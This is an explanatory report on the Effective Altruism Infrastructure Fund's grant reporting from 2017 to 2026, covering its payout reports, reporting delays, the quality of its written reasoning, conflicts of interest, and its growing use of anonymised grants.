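# How the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund Reports Its Grants

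## What does the fund publish, and how often has it reported?

Effective altruism is a social movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. They work mostly on global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes, including those that advanced artificial intelligence might cause.

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) pays for projects that support the effective altruism movement, including student and city groups, podcasts, career advice, research into which causes matter most, and websites that raise money for charities. It is run by EA Funds, which also has funds for animal welfare, global health and development, and the long-term future. *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund*, the fund's page on the EA Funds website, states that it aims to give projects better access to "talent, capital, and knowledge".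 Donors pay into a common pool, and fund managers evaluate applications and recommend grants. Donors therefore choose the fund but not the grants, and depend on what EA Funds publishes to find out where the money went.

### Names, managers and donors

The fund opened in 2017 as the EA Community Fund and became the EA Meta Fund in 2018. "Meta" referred to its support for work that helps other charitable work. EA Funds later edited Beckstead's *July 2018* (2018) to use that name and added a note about the change. The fund had its present name, the EA Infrastructure Fund, by EA Funds' *November 2020* (2020).

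Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at the large foundation Open Philanthropy, first ran the fund alone. A committee of five took over in late 2018: Luke Ding, Alex Foster, Denise Melchin, Matt Wage and Tara Mac Aulay. They gave the reasons for their first grants in *November 2018* (EA Funds, 2018) and posted the same decisions under the same title on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site (Ding, Foster and colleagues, 2018). Max Daniel chaired a new team from 2021. By the time *June 2023* appeared (Barnes and Zhang, 2023), Daniel had stepped down and Caleb Parikh, the head of EA Funds, was interim chair. According to Besceli (2025), the managers in late 2025 were Harri Besceli and Jamie Harris, and EA Funds had just merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that runs conferences and supports local groups.

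Individuals and a few very large donors give to the fund. It received $1.4 million in donations between January and November 2021, while its managers expected to grant more than $5 million that year. *EA Infrastructure Fund November 2021 grant recommendations* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) reports that the managers applied elsewhere to cover the shortfall, and received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy and $699,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn. In 2023, Open Philanthropy offered two dollars for every dollar from other donors, up to $3.5 million.

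Some of the money goes to AI safety. EA Funds' *July 2020* (2020) lists $200,000 for the Future of Humanity Foundation, a new charity meant to take over administrative work from an Oxford institute whose researchers studied AI alignment and governance, among other things. In late 2021, another $200,000 went to Cambridge Effective Altruism. Buck Shlegeris, one of the fund's managers, wrote in the report by Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues that the group had already done valuable work by setting up AGI Safety Fundamentals, a programme for people new to the field.

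### The two records

A payout report describes the grants from one round or period, with amounts and usually some of the managers' reasoning. The grants database is a public list with one entry per grant, giving the fund, the recipient, the amount and a short summary of the project. The database is much newer than the payout reports. Parikh announced it under a forum username on 18 October 2022 (calebp (2022), *EA Funds has a Public Grants Database*).

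The fund has published fifteen payout reports since December 2017. The first, EA Funds' *December 2017* (2018), covers a single grant. The pages for the middle rounds, EA Funds' *March 2019* (2019), *July 2019* (2019), *November 2019* (2019) and *March 2020* (2020), each open with a payout date, a total and a list of recipients. EA Funds' *EA Infrastructure Fund* (2020) adds three grants from outside the regular rounds. The list on the fund's page runs only from the May 2021 report by the EA Infrastructure Fund (2021) to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues' *March 2024* (2024).

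| Report | Grants covered | Date | Total | Number of grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | One grant | Paid 15 Jan 2018 | $83,264 | 1 |
| July 2018 | One round | Paid 15 Aug 2018 | $526,000 | 3 |
| November 2018 | One round | Paid 30 Nov 2018 | $129,000 | 8 |
| March 2019 | One round | Paid 8 Mar 2019 | $512,000 | 10 |
| July 2019 | One round | Paid 24 Aug 2019 | $466,000 | 9 |
| November 2019 | One round | Paid 22 Nov 2019 | $330,000 | 4 |
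| March 2020 | One round | Paid 27 Mar 2020 | $522,000 | 6 |
| July 2020 | One round | Paid 7 Aug 2020 | $838,000 | 7 |
| Off-cycle 2020 | Grants between rounds | Paid 1 Sep 2020 | $77,500 | 3 |
| November 2020 | One round | Paid 1 Dec 2020 | $433,500 | 7 |
| May 2021 | Round paid 2 Apr 2021 | Published 3 June 2021 | $1,221,178 | Not on the fund's page |
| November 2021 | May to Aug 2021 | Published 24 Dec 2021 | $1,700,346 | 42 |
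| Late 2021 | Sep to Dec 2021 | Published about mid-July 2022 | $2,445,941 | 68 |
| June 2023 | 1 Jan 2022 to 15 June 2023 | Published 26 Oct 2023 | $2,079,927 (2023 only) | 83 (2023 only) |
| March 2024 | 16 June 2023 to 31 Mar 2024 | Published 27 May 2024 | $1,386,854 | 41 |

The reports up to 2020 give a payout date but no publication date. The two dates were probably close together, since the managers wrote about their grants in the future tense in November 2018 and March 2019, and Ding, Foster and colleagues (2019) recalled that the March report went up on the EA Funds site that same month. They kept it off the forum until CEA had finished its due diligence.

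Two of the counts differ from those on EA Funds' pages. The July 2018 page lists five grantees because Beckstead wrote one report for two funds; only 80,000 Hours, CEA and Founders Pledge received money from this fund. The November 2020 page lists eight, but a private donor paid for one of them, a $13,000 project called EA Giving Tuesday.

### The missing year

The June 2023 report is the easiest to misread because the fund's page lists it as "2023 Q2", with $2,079,927 and 83 grantees. A reader of that list would wrongly conclude that the fund never reported on 2022.

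The report goes back to 1 January 2022, and Barnes and Zhang gave totals for all of that year. The fund received 595 applications for a total of $77.8 million. The managers rejected 77 without a full evaluation and recommended 264 of the remaining 518, for $11,265,585. The $2,079,927 and the 83 grantees are for 2023 alone, as are all the grant write-ups, each of which describes and justifies a single grant. Barnes and Zhang preferred 2023 grants as examples because they better represented the fund's standards after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruist causes.

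A payout report covers 2022 but gives only totals, so anyone who wants to see individual grants from that year has to use the database. The headline totals of the five reports on the fund's page add up to $8.8 million, which is less than the managers recommended in 2022 alone. All fifteen reports together come to about $12.8 million.

The later totals are also not strictly comparable with each other. Barnes and Zhang counted money that the managers had recommended, while Zhang and colleagues counted money paid out, which was $1,386,854, compared with $1,697,882 recommended. The 2023 figures stop on 5 June, with 34 applications still under evaluation, and the next report starts on 16 June, so any grant that the managers approved in between could be missing from both counts.

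### One grant in the first year

The fund's reporting problems began with slow grantmaking. EA Funds launched in February 2017, and by the following summer the Community Fund had made only one grant, of $83,264, for a community-building organisation in Sweden.

On 23 July 2018 Evan Gaensbauer, a community member who was not a donor to the fund, complained about this at length in *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (Gaensbauer, 2018). In April the Community Fund had held $206,271 unspent, or 71% of everything it had taken in. By July the balance was almost $600,000. The promised updates had not come either. One CEA employee had told Gaensbauer to expect plans for more grants and more transparency before July, and another had promised a post within a couple of weeks. Beckstead had written that he would spend the whole balance by 1 July at the latest,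 and that he then expected to make grants and update donors about once a year.

Gaensbauer pointed out that the managers of the global health and animal welfare funds were making grants and answering questions every few months. Gaensbauer ended the post by calling for extra managers and a clear plan, and by asking people to stop giving to the two neglected funds until something changed.

Beckstead replied the same day. He wrote that he had recently recommended grants that would use up all the money, which had become more urgent after an influx of cryptocurrency donations. He had been slow because he could make most of the grants he liked through Open Philanthropy, which had far more to spend, so he focused on that. He had no plans to make grants more often. He agreed that a manager with more time would probably be better, if a suitable one could be found, and said this was being considered.

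The payout followed on 15 August. Gaensbauer's post did not cause it, since Beckstead had already chosen the grants. It is harder to tell whether the post changed how often the fund made grants. Beckstead had planned to continue with one round a year, but within four months a committee was in charge and making its first grants. The complaint may have sped up that change, but Beckstead's reply suggests the idea was already being considered.

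### Three rounds a year

The Meta Fund committee aimed to make grants in March, July and November, according to EA Funds' off-cycle report of 2020. It kept to this schedule fairly well, with seven regular rounds between 30 November 2018 and 1 December 2020, or one every four months. There were minor delays. The committee had announced its second round for February 2019 but paid it on 8 March, and both "July" rounds went out in August.

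The fund also began paying out donations sooner. Ding, Foster and colleagues (2020) noted that the March 2020 grants came from donations made between 1 November 2019 and 4 February 2020. The payout was on 27 March, so those donations had waited between 52 and 147 days, whereas in 2018 a donation could have waited well over a year.

The committee sometimes made a grant between rounds when a project could not wait for the next one. It did this three times in the first eight months of 2020 and published a separate report with its reasons. This was the steadiest period of reporting in the fund's history, though it was also easy to sustain because the four reports of 2020 contain only 23 grants in total.

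### Rolling applications and longer waits

In 2021 the new team began to accept applications at any time. The number of grants rose steeply, to 42 from May to August and 68 in the next four months. Under fixed rounds, each payout had given the managers a natural occasion to publish a report, but rolling decisions provided no regular date for one. The people who would have written the reports also had to read the applications.

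Readers can calculate the wait between a payout and its published report from the dates. A report on a single payout has one wait. For a report on a longer period, the shortest wait runs from the last day of the period to publication, and the longest runs from the first day.

| Grants | Published | Shortest wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid 2 Apr 2021 | 3 June 2021 | 62 days | 62 days |
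| May to Aug 2021 | 24 Dec 2021 | 115 days | 237 days |
| Sep to Dec 2021 | About mid-July 2022 | About 195 days | About 315 days |
| 1 Jan 2022 to 15 June 2023 | 26 Oct 2023 | 133 days | 663 days |
| 16 June 2023 to 31 Mar 2024 | 27 May 2024 | 57 days | 346 days |

If anything, the figure of 663 days makes the fund's reporting look better than it was, because the fund finally reported the grants of early 2022 only as part of a yearly total. The quarter labels on the fund's page hide most of this. The page lists a report from October 2023 under the second quarter of 2023, and the report on September to December 2021 under the first quarter of 2022, several months before it was published.

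In the first half of 2022, someone asked on the forum whether EAIF and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), its sibling for work on the long-term future, had given up on reports for lack of capacity. Someone replied that EAIF's next report would come out before the end of June and that more would probably follow. It came out about two weeks late. Others in the thread said that even a bare list of grants and amounts would be better than nothing, and that EA Funds could generate one from its internal records every couple of months.

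In the July report, Daniel and colleagues said they were working on a new way to share information that would shorten the delay, so this was "likely going to be the last EAIF payout report in the familiar format". The database followed in October. Parikh admitted that the reports had come out much more slowly than he would have liked, and hoped that database entries would generally appear soon after each payout. He also suggested explaining a few grants each month in more detail. In February 2023, EA Funds added a file that anyone could download and analyse.

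As predicted, the two reports since then, from October 2023 and May 2024, explain a selection of grants and only list the rest. The database was not updated as promptly as hoped, at least at first. A reader commented under the forum version of the June 2023 report by Barnes and Zhang that the database had only 24 projects for 2023, worth about $204,000, or less than a tenth of the money in the report. Adding a batch labeled late 2022 brought this to 54 projects and $1.17 million, though the reader could not tell how many of those belonged in the total. A perfect match was never likely, because some recipients ask EA Funds to leave them out of the public list. But the report covered grants up to early June and came out in late October, so there had been more than four months to update the database.

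By 12 April 2026, EA Funds' *Grants Database* had grown to 1,591 grants from all four EA Funds, dated between 2017 and 2025. Readers have to filter the list to see EAIF's grants.

### After March 2024

The fund's page, as stored on 15 November 2026, has no payout report later than "2024 Q2". Despite its label, that report only covers grants up to 31 March 2024, the day before the quarter began. When the page was stored, grants made since then had gone up to two years and seven months without a payout report.

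Some information has appeared outside the payout reports. In a fundraising post in late 2025, Besceli wrote that EAIF had made 40 grants for $1.4 million in 2024 and 34 grants for $2.4 million so far in 2025, with another $0.4 million likely before the end of the year. The last payout report covers the first three months of 2024, so it includes some of these 74 grants, but most of the period has no report. Besceli also wrote that 29% of the 2024 money went to services and infrastructure for the community, 26% to local and student groups, and 18% to research. Four of the five grants that the fund's page presents as having had outstanding outcomes are from the second half of 2024, and the page describes each of these four in one line.

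Besceli ended the post by promising further updates, including a payout report on the fund's previous grantmaking. Besceli first wrote that these would come within weeks, then decided that this was too optimistic and changed it to "over the next few months". About a year later, the report was still not on the fund's page.

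## How fully have the reports explained the decisions?

To judge a grant, a donor needs to know what the recipient planned to do, why the managers expected it to work, what worried them, and what would persuade them to fund the recipient again. It also helps to know whose reasoning it was and whether that person had ties to the recipient. The fund's reports vary a lot on all of these points. The table describes a typical write-up from each period. For June 2023 and March 2024, it covers only the grants that the managers chose to highlight.

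| Report | Plan | Evidence | Doubts | Renewal test | Whose reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | One phrase | Track record, a conversation | A near miss elsewhere | None | Beckstead |
| July 2018 | General advice on spending | Links to Open Philanthropy | None | None | Beckstead |
| Meta Fund, 2019–20 | Yes | Yes | Mostly left out | Sometimes | The committee |
| May 2021 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | A named manager |
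| May to Aug 2021 | Yes | Brief | Some | Some | A named manager |
| Sep to Dec 2021 | Mostly | Some | Few | Rare | A named manager |
| June 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rare | A named investigator |
| March 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some | Mostly unnamed managers |

### Beckstead's short explanations

The December 2017 report by EA Funds describes the fund's first grant, to EA Sweden, in about 80 words. Beckstead had talked to Will MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the movement, about applications that "barely missed the cut" at EA Grants, a separate programme. MacAskill recommended an applicant called Markus, whose surname the report omits, because of his community building in Cambridge and Sweden and a conversation they had had. Beckstead read the application and "was inclined to agree". The report describes the project only as "An EA community building organization in Sweden."

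Beckstead was frank about how he reached the decision. He told donors that another programme had passed over the application and that the idea came from MacAskill, but not what the money would buy, how long it would last or how anyone would tell whether it had worked.

Beckstead's joint report for two funds in July 2018 covers seven grants worth about $1.44 million. For his opinions of the organisations, he linked to write-ups by Open Philanthropy, his employer. His own text is mostly about the amounts, which he set roughly in proportion to staff numbers. He suggested that recipients spend the money on saving staff time, for example through childcare or better electronics. He left out university groups because he thought their rules would make such spending difficult.

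Three quarters of this fund's share, $393,939, went to Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to promise charity part of the proceeds from selling their companies. Beckstead wrote nothing specific about it. Donors could learn from an Open Philanthropy write-up why he rated an organisation highly, but probably not why it also needed their money. The question was fair because he also wrote that the recipients' work was much less short of funding than before.

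Donors had to look elsewhere for Beckstead's general approach. In an April 2018 update, which Gaensbauer quoted in full, Beckstead wrote that he rarely gave much thought to unsolicited proposals without "a strong recommendation from a trusted source". He lacked the time to vet them, and he worried that weak projects could represent important ideas badly or keep better projects from starting. This explains why he relied so heavily on MacAskill's word for the Swedish grant. But as Gaensbauer pointed out, donors could still read on the fund's page that the manager had a record of funding newer organisations and would probably continue to do so.

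### The Meta Fund's favourable half

The committee that succeeded Beckstead wrote much more. The July 2019 report by EA Funds describes each of nine recipients and then gives the committee's reasons. One grant gave HIPE, a careers network inside the British civil service, $40,000 towards one full-time employee for two years. The committee liked the idea because a similar model had worked for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, and they trusted the two founding volunteers. They also disclosed that both founders were now working mainly on other projects and that HIPE had not yet decided who would be on its central team. Any further money would depend on the strength of that team.

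Some of the reasoning was easy to check. RC Forward, a donation platform for Canadians, had moved $3.3 million to charities in 2018 on a budget of about $50,000. The committee could not tell how much of this people would have given anyway, but calculated that the platform would more than cover its costs if it had caused 2% of the donations. This is correct, since 2% of $3.3 million is $66,000, which is more than the budget.

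The committee wrote that they had taken risks and reservations into account but would not discuss them in these reports. The reports still mention a few, as with HIPE, but they mostly give the arguments in favour. This is a weakness because it makes it hard for donors to tell a strong grant from a marginal one.

The March 2020 report by EA Funds has the same policy, with some shortcuts. The committee copied much of the case for two recipients from earlier reports, and said so. The report also has no write-up for the $150,000 grant to 80,000 Hours, which was 29% of the round, because the committee was still reviewing the charity in more depth and planned to explain that grant and the next one together.

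The committee kept that promise in the July 2020 report by EA Funds. It reviewed the charity's articles, podcast, job board and personal advice, with figures for each, including 33 new pieces of content published against a target of 50. The committee then admitted that, despite these figures, it kept returning to one qualitative argument, that if a shortage of skilled people is holding back the most important causes, spending too little on the problem is much worse than spending too much. Publishing that argument was useful because a donor who rejected it could give elsewhere.

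### May 2021

The EA Infrastructure Fund (2021) published its fullest report for the new team's first round. It covers 26 grants, and the managers called it "unusually thorough". They wrote in the first person under their own names. Daniel also wrote up two grants that the previous managers had made, explaining that he was working from their documents and had not been directly involved.

One of the grants was $30,000 for Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that two members of the community had recently started. Shlegeris thought that Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had done a lot of good by introducing people to the subject, drawing in those who already knew a little, and helping engaged viewers follow recent work. He considered the new channel's videos "nowhere near as well-made", but still wanted its makers to try for a while because they were dedicated, understood the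 ideas, welcomed feedback and had a contact who might advise them about YouTube.

He thought the channel would most likely never produce much strong content, though its makers would still gain experience with video. If they applied again, he would judge the quality of their work and give little weight to views or subscribers.

A donor can follow this argument and disagree with any step. But Shlegeris did not say how many videos the money would pay for or over what period, and his renewal test depends on his own taste. Donors also have to take some things on trust in other write-ups. For example, he supported a $30,000 grant to the Czech national group partly because "someone who I trust" liked it.

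Daniel was more open about his uncertainty. The Effective Institutions Project asked for $70,000 to work on improving how important institutions make decisions, and received $20,417. Daniel was somewhat sceptical that its leaders and strategy were strong enough to shape the movement's work in this area, but he also doubted his own ability to judge them and feared rejecting a good project by mistake. He wrote that the managers had at first disagreed about a children's book on human progress, and he listed the objections. He was also unsure how high the minimum standard for a grant should be, and could imagine a reasonable strategy under which the whole team made fewer than five grants.

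Ben Kuhn, a guest manager, did the most to make his doubts about a grant testable. He gave Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, $50,000 to improve its work on grassroots activism, despite "serious reservations" about its research. He put the chance of a convincing update at about 30%. Readers could enter their own forecasts of whether at least one outside expert would rate the new research 4 or better out of 5 by January 2022, and three of them chose 40%, 43% and 45%. Another reader liked the idea but pointed out that the answer depended heavily on how many experts the fund would ask. Jonas Vollmer, the temporary chair, guessed it would ask one to three.

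The report drew 99 comments on the forum, many of them grateful. One reader went from "strongly skeptical to tentatively excited" about the children's book and felt more comfortable about donating in future. The detail also let readers object to specific grants. A donor posting as weeatquince thought that some belonged with LTFF, such as $100,000 for a British policy centre working on extreme risks and $88,557 for a doctoral thesis on longtermism, the view that the long-term future matters enormously. This made the donor slightly less likely to give to EAIF. Michael Plant, another commenter, worried that EAIF could become a second LTFF without its donors' consent.

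Vollmer replied that the recipients had simply applied to EAIF, and that moving applications between funds took time. Weeatquince later withdrew the complaint after deciding that the fund's scope was broader than it had first seemed. This argument would have been much harder to have without the write-ups.

### Why the managers wrote less

The next report, by Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021), is less detailed. The managers explained that they were short of time, so longer reports "trade off directly with our grantmaking ability". They also thought further detail would bring diminishing returns after the May report and a public question-and-answer session.

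The managers were indeed short of time. The number of grants had risen from 26 to 42, and they showed each write-up to the recipient before publishing it, which added to the work. But they also wrote that getting more good applications would help much more than spending longer on the ones they had, and suspected that any spare hours should go into seeking out new projects. So writing a longer report would probably have hurt mainly the search for new projects, rather than decisions about existing applications.

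Someone who has read what Shlegeris wrote about one YouTube channel can roughly guess how he would think about the next, but not that channel's plans or weaknesses, so the point about diminishing returns is only partly right. The managers had also approved 71% of the applications they evaluated in full, so donors could not learn much about quality from approval alone.

It is hard to show that more detailed reports increase donations. From January to November 2021, the year of its most thorough report, the fund received about $300,000 less than in the same months of 2020. Too much else changed in that time for this to be strong evidence either way.

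Repeat grants show most clearly what donors lost. In May 2021, Shlegeris wrote that he would judge a team supporting student groups by whether the people running those groups had found it particularly helpful, and by the quality of its materials. The next report lists another $105,318 for the team. Shlegeris wrote that there was "solid evidence" that its summer programme had produced a lot of value, but he did not describe the evidence or mention either criterion. Later that year the team received a further $174,000, again with praise but no findings on either criterion.

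Reports in the shorter format could still be candid. Michael Aird, a guest manager, recommended $239,200 for Effective Thesis, which helps students choose research topics, while calling its work "decent but not amazing". He had also made forecasts about most of his grants but kept them private because some were sensitive and many would have needed a lot of context.

Parikh took the same view of the trade-off in 2022. Posting as calebp, he called the old reports "excellent" but preferred managers to spend their limited time evaluating grants. Another option was to have someone else write the reports. Zhang described this in a report for the Animal Welfare Fund, a sister fund that had also stopped prioritising public reports. Zhang had joined EA Funds full-time and was trying to streamline the writing so that regular reports would not take up too much of the managers' time.

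### Bare entries and missing reasons

For September to December 2021, Daniel and colleagues gave only a name and an amount for some student and local groups. Caltech Effective Altruism received $8,656, Swarthmore $1,600 and Chicago Rationality $750. The entry for EA Williams ends in a colon with nothing after it. Six such entries name their recipients, the largest being $20,000 for the Berkeley Good Futures Society. The six add up to $49,518, or 2% of the total. They appear under a heading for group organising, so a reader can at least guess the purpose.

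The lack of explanation matters more for the largest grant, $300,000 to Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains people to start new charities. The entry describes the programme and the likely focus of the next course, but gives no reason for the grant and mentions no doubts. When the Meta Fund gave Charity Entrepreneurship $153,000 in March 2020, the committee discussed the organisation's rising budget, its founders' record and an earlier worry, since eased, that the new charities would struggle to raise money.

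Other managers still stated their reservations. Hutchinson wanted Gi Effektivt, a Norwegian donation site that received $270,500, to do more to introduce donors to other ways of doing good. The long delay before publication also let the managers include a few outcomes. For example, the grant to a group at Carnegie Mellon University had ended early because its main organiser was taking time off for another project.

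### A selection with reasons

In the June 2023 report, Barnes and Zhang explained nine of the year's 83 grants. These nine were worth about $325,000, or 16% of the money. Many of the write-ups are as informative as those of May 2021. Barnes divided each of his into what the project was, why the managers recommended it and what they were unsure about. He also said that he had investigated these grants as an assistant but had not voted on them.

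One grant was $21,800 to print and send out about 4,000 extra copies of *The Life You Can Save*, a book about giving to charity. The managers estimated from the record of the charity behind the book that this would lead to about $350,000 in donations. They guessed that the money would do a quarter to a third as much good per dollar as donations to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. After making the grant, some of them decided that they had overestimated how many of the donations would not have been made otherwise, though they still thought the grant worthwhile. They did not publish a revised estimate. The May 2021 report came out too soon after its grants to include this kind of second look.

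The managers picked grants that seemed especially impactful or that illustrated their reasoning well. This is a sensible way to write an interesting report, but donors cannot use these examples to judge the average grant.

The same problem is worse in the March 2024 report. Zhang and colleagues discussed eight grants and listed the rest with about a line each. EA Funds had not yet paid two of the eight, and the other six total about $80,000. The report gives one sentence to the largest paid grant, $233,000 for career advice and community building among British civil servants. It gives several reasons for a $6,050 grant to free the philosopher Richard Chappell from teaching one course, along with a paragraph of Zhang's personal views.

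Those views were an experiment to make the report "less dry and factual". Zhang worried that the benefits of Chappell's work would be hard to trace, both for the managers and for donors assessing the fund. He also questioned a $23,000 subsidy for an office in Amsterdam. He wrote that funders might do better to give organisations money and let them decide whether to spend it on desks, although shared offices can lead to new collaborations.

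The write-up of the office grant gives enough numbers for readers to form their own view. The managers valued the extra work done there at about €30,000, and the grant covered about 40% of the costs. If both figures are for the same year, the extra work was worth more than the grant but less than the full cost of the office, so the case for the office also depended on the connections people made there. The managers had not yet found a clear success from those connections.

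Zhang's main role was communications, so his opinions tell us less about the decisions than the signed write-ups of 2021 do. Writing on the managers' behalf also led to at least one misunderstanding. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they would be excited for the community's work "to look more like Richard's", and a reader asked whether the managers wanted the whole movement to change direction. The reply was that the meaning had been "lost-in-translation", and it quoted a more modest sentence from the internal evaluation. The existence of that evaluation suggests that, by 2024 at least, managers were writing down reasons that EA Funds could have edited for publication.

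The one-line entries did not always make clear even what a grant was for. A Londoner who knew Newspeak House, an events venue, was surprised that it had received $31,888 as a "community hub" and asked what it was supposed to have been doing. Another commenter replied that it had hosted one to three local effective altruism events a month.

### The March 2024 totals

Zhang and colleagues broke the grants down into six categories that add up to $1,296,792, which is $90,062 less than their stated total of $1,386,854. They left out a seventh category, Individual Funding, which they defined in the appendix. The forum version of the report lists three such grants: $15,794.74 for a doctor changing careers, $28,061.22 for someone exploring work on AI alignment, and $46,000 for someone moving into AI safety. These add up to $89,856, or $90,061 if the doctor's grant is rounded to $16,000, as it is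 in the highlights. With that rounding, the missing category accounts for all but a dollar of the gap.

More seriously, the total is supposed to include only money paid out, but the $216,535 for research includes the two grants that EA Funds had not yet paid: $6,050 for Chappell and $168,000 to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. Without them, the total is about $1.21 million.

The grant counts are also inconsistent. The six categories add up to the stated 41 grants without counting Individual Funding, while the full table has 44 rows and leaves out both unpaid grants. Zhang and colleagues warned that exchange rates and returned money might make the figures slightly off, but neither would explain these differences.

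### Conflicts of interest

The managers have disclosed conflicts of interest since at least 2019. In July of that year, the Meta Fund committee gave $200,000 to 80,000 Hours, partly because of its new headhunting service. The committee disclosed that Peter McIntyre, who ran the service, would join it in September and would have no say over grants to the charity. The July 2020 notes are shorter. McIntyre, Ding and Beckstead each stood aside from one grant, but the report gives no reasons.

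In May 2021, after a change to his plan for managing conflicts of interest, Daniel "retroactively" recused himself from the $88,557 grant for a doctoral thesis at Oxford, where he had a position. It is unclear from the note whether the other managers then reconsidered the grant.

A manager who does not vote on a grant can still influence the decision. In mid-2021 the fund gave $308,043 to Metaculus, a forecasting website, in two grants. Aird was working with Metaculus on a forecasting tournament and did not vote, but he gathered the information and gave the other managers his thoughts. He disclosed this, so donors could take it into account. In the same report, Shlegeris supported giving $50,000 for computing infrastructure for AI safety researchers, and wrote that one recipient's skills had impressed him when they worked together. He offered this as evidence for the grant and did not discuss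 it as a possible conflict of interest.

In March 2024, Zhang disclosed that he had worked for Rethink Priorities when the fund approved three grants to it, totaling $192,000. He said he had played no part in those decisions, but he was the main author of the report that explained them to donors. The full table also lists a fourth grant to Rethink Priorities, for $10,000 in December 2023, which his note does not cover.

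## Which grants are anonymous or left out, and why?

Some recipients don't want donors to know they received a grant, but donors can only notice a conflict of interest if they know who received the money. The fund lists an anonymised grant with its amount and purpose but without the recipient's name. It leaves an unreported grant out of the public list. For a referred grant, the managers pass the application to a private donor, who pays instead of the fund.

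Unreported, anonymised and referred grants affect donors differently, though critics often treat them all as secrecy. Donors learn almost nothing about how their money is used in an unreported grant. With an anonymised grant, they can at least object to the purpose. A referred grant uses none of the fund's money, and may be referred for reasons unrelated to privacy. In early 2021, EA Funds told applicants that it might refer them to other funders if it was short of money or if they were for-profit start-ups. In their report on late 2021, Daniel and colleagues named the recipients of three of five referred grants. One was Claire Wang, whose $100,000 grant was to support meetups of readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten.

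### How public reports became optional

Applicants could ask for anonymity before the fund had a formal policy on it. In the same early 2021 post, EA Funds wrote that EAIF and LTFF could pay people without disclosing personal information about them in payout reports. EAIF repeated the offer in its unusually thorough May 2021 report, perhaps because the managers expected the long write-ups to put people off. They noted that "Detailed reports are not mandatory" and that applicants could ask for a shorter one on the form. If reporting was still a problem, the managers could make the grant anonymous or refer it to a private donor. In June, EA Funds went slightly further and offered "anonymous grants without public reporting".

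In an early case, described in Daniel and colleagues' report on May to August 2021, an applicant wanted more than $100,000 to start an organisation that would solve certain operational problems for charities. The managers first gave $10,000 for preparation, including $5,000 for legal fees. They withheld the applicant's name because they thought there was a strong case that the applicant's identity and plans were sensitive. If they funded the full plan, they would work out with the applicant which details they could share.

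*Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees* (abergal and Jonas_, 2021), a post dated 13 November 2021, made explicit that any applicant could choose not to have a public report. Asya Bergal, who posts as "abergal", was in charge of LTFF. For individuals and new organisations, this choice would "very rarely" affect the decision, and EA Funds would contact anyone for whom it made a substantial difference. For established organisations, it might slightly reduce the chance of funding, but they could still ask EA Funds to leave individual people out of their reports. If the managers were uncomfortable making a grant privately with EA Funds' money, they might ask to forward the application to a private donor or another large funder.

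The post gives no reason for treating organisations more strictly, but Bergal's examples in the comments were about individuals, such as someone who wanted money for mental health support and did not want this widely known. An established organisation has less to lose from this kind of disclosure.

An older EA Funds application page, with deadlines for 2021 and 2022, told applicants to select whether they wanted a public report and encouraged those who preferred private funding to apply. The same wording was still in use in 2025, according to a copy in *EA Infrastructure Fund Grant*, a page on the funding-search site Grantable. In January 2026, EA Funds' *Get funding for your high-impact project* listed "Can I request for my grant to be private?" as a frequently asked question, so the option has probably survived the merger with CEA.

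### How much money is involved

The managers have published different figures in each report, so the table has large gaps. The figure for anonymised grants in late 2021 is the number of entries without a name.

| Period | Fund's own grants | Anonymised | Unreported | Referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sep to Dec 2021 | $2,445,941 | 3 grants, $20,578 | 2 grants, $11,667 | 5 grants, $261,530 |
| 2022 | $11,265,585 | No figure | No figure | 10 applications, $59,289 |
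| Jan to June 2023 | $2,079,927 | No figure | No figure | 1 application, $10,000 |
| June 2023 to Mar 2024 | $1,386,854 | 8 recipients, $521,206 | 1 recipient, $2,500 | No figure |

Unreported grants equaled only 0.5% and 0.2% of the reported money in the two periods with figures. Referred grants equaled 10.7% of the fund's own grants in late 2021 but only about 0.5% in 2022 and early 2023. Two of the five referrals in 2021 were also anonymous. One was $55,000 for three months spent looking for a very large new project to launch, and the other was $13,530 for developing software to trade cryptocurrencies.

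Anonymised grants rose from 0.8% of the money in late 2021 to 37.6% in the last report. The late 2021 figure is low partly because many of those applicants must have applied before EA Funds announced the new policy. A single grant of $233,000 accounts for part of the later figure, but without it anonymous grants would still be about 18% of the total.

The figures for anonymous grants in the last report do not quite agree. Zhang and colleagues wrote that eight recipients had asked for anonymity and had received $521,206 in total, but their full table has nine anonymous rows, which add up to about $478,624. The extra row may be a second grant to one recipient, since two of the rows are for a part-time community builder in East Asia, both dated July 2023. The totals still differ by about $42,600. The general warning about exchange rates and returned grants might cover some of this, but there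 is no specific explanation. On either figure, more than a third of the money went to recipients whose names donors could not see.

The most important gap is in 2022, the year with by far the most money. Barnes and Zhang counted the referrals for that year but not the anonymised or unreported grants. The database doesn't provide those counts either, because calebp announced it as a list of public grants only. For the period since March 2024, Besceli gave totals by type of project but no figures on anonymity.

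### A doctor and some civil servants

The managers can explain a grant in detail without naming the recipient. Barnes and Zhang wrote at length about two anonymised grants from 2023, and donors learned more about one of them than about most grants to named recipients. It gave $15,500 to someone who was moving from a PhD into a biosecurity career and had an emergency shortage of money. The managers had no time to form their own view of the applicant, so they relied mostly on experts in the field, all of whom were keen for the fund to help. The recipient explored several jobs, decided to finish the PhD, and planned to return $5,500.

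The other was a $52,500 stipend for someone to support an online effective altruism group. The managers liked the recipient's experience but were unsure whether extra staff for the group would be worth the cost. The write-up mentions enough of the recipient's past projects that people who worked on them could probably identify the recipient. Longer explanations make this more likely, and Bergal had already acknowledged that earlier anonymous write-ups were more detailed than people would like.

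In the March 2024 report, Zhang said he included an anonymised grant among the highlights because the fund had received complaints about the opacity of such decisions. The grant gave a medical doctor about $16,000 to spend three months moving towards a new career, probably in biosecurity. The managers thought the doctor was likely quite competent and had a rare combination of skills and experience. They also admitted they had been too busy to check some details of the doctor's plans and connections in the community.

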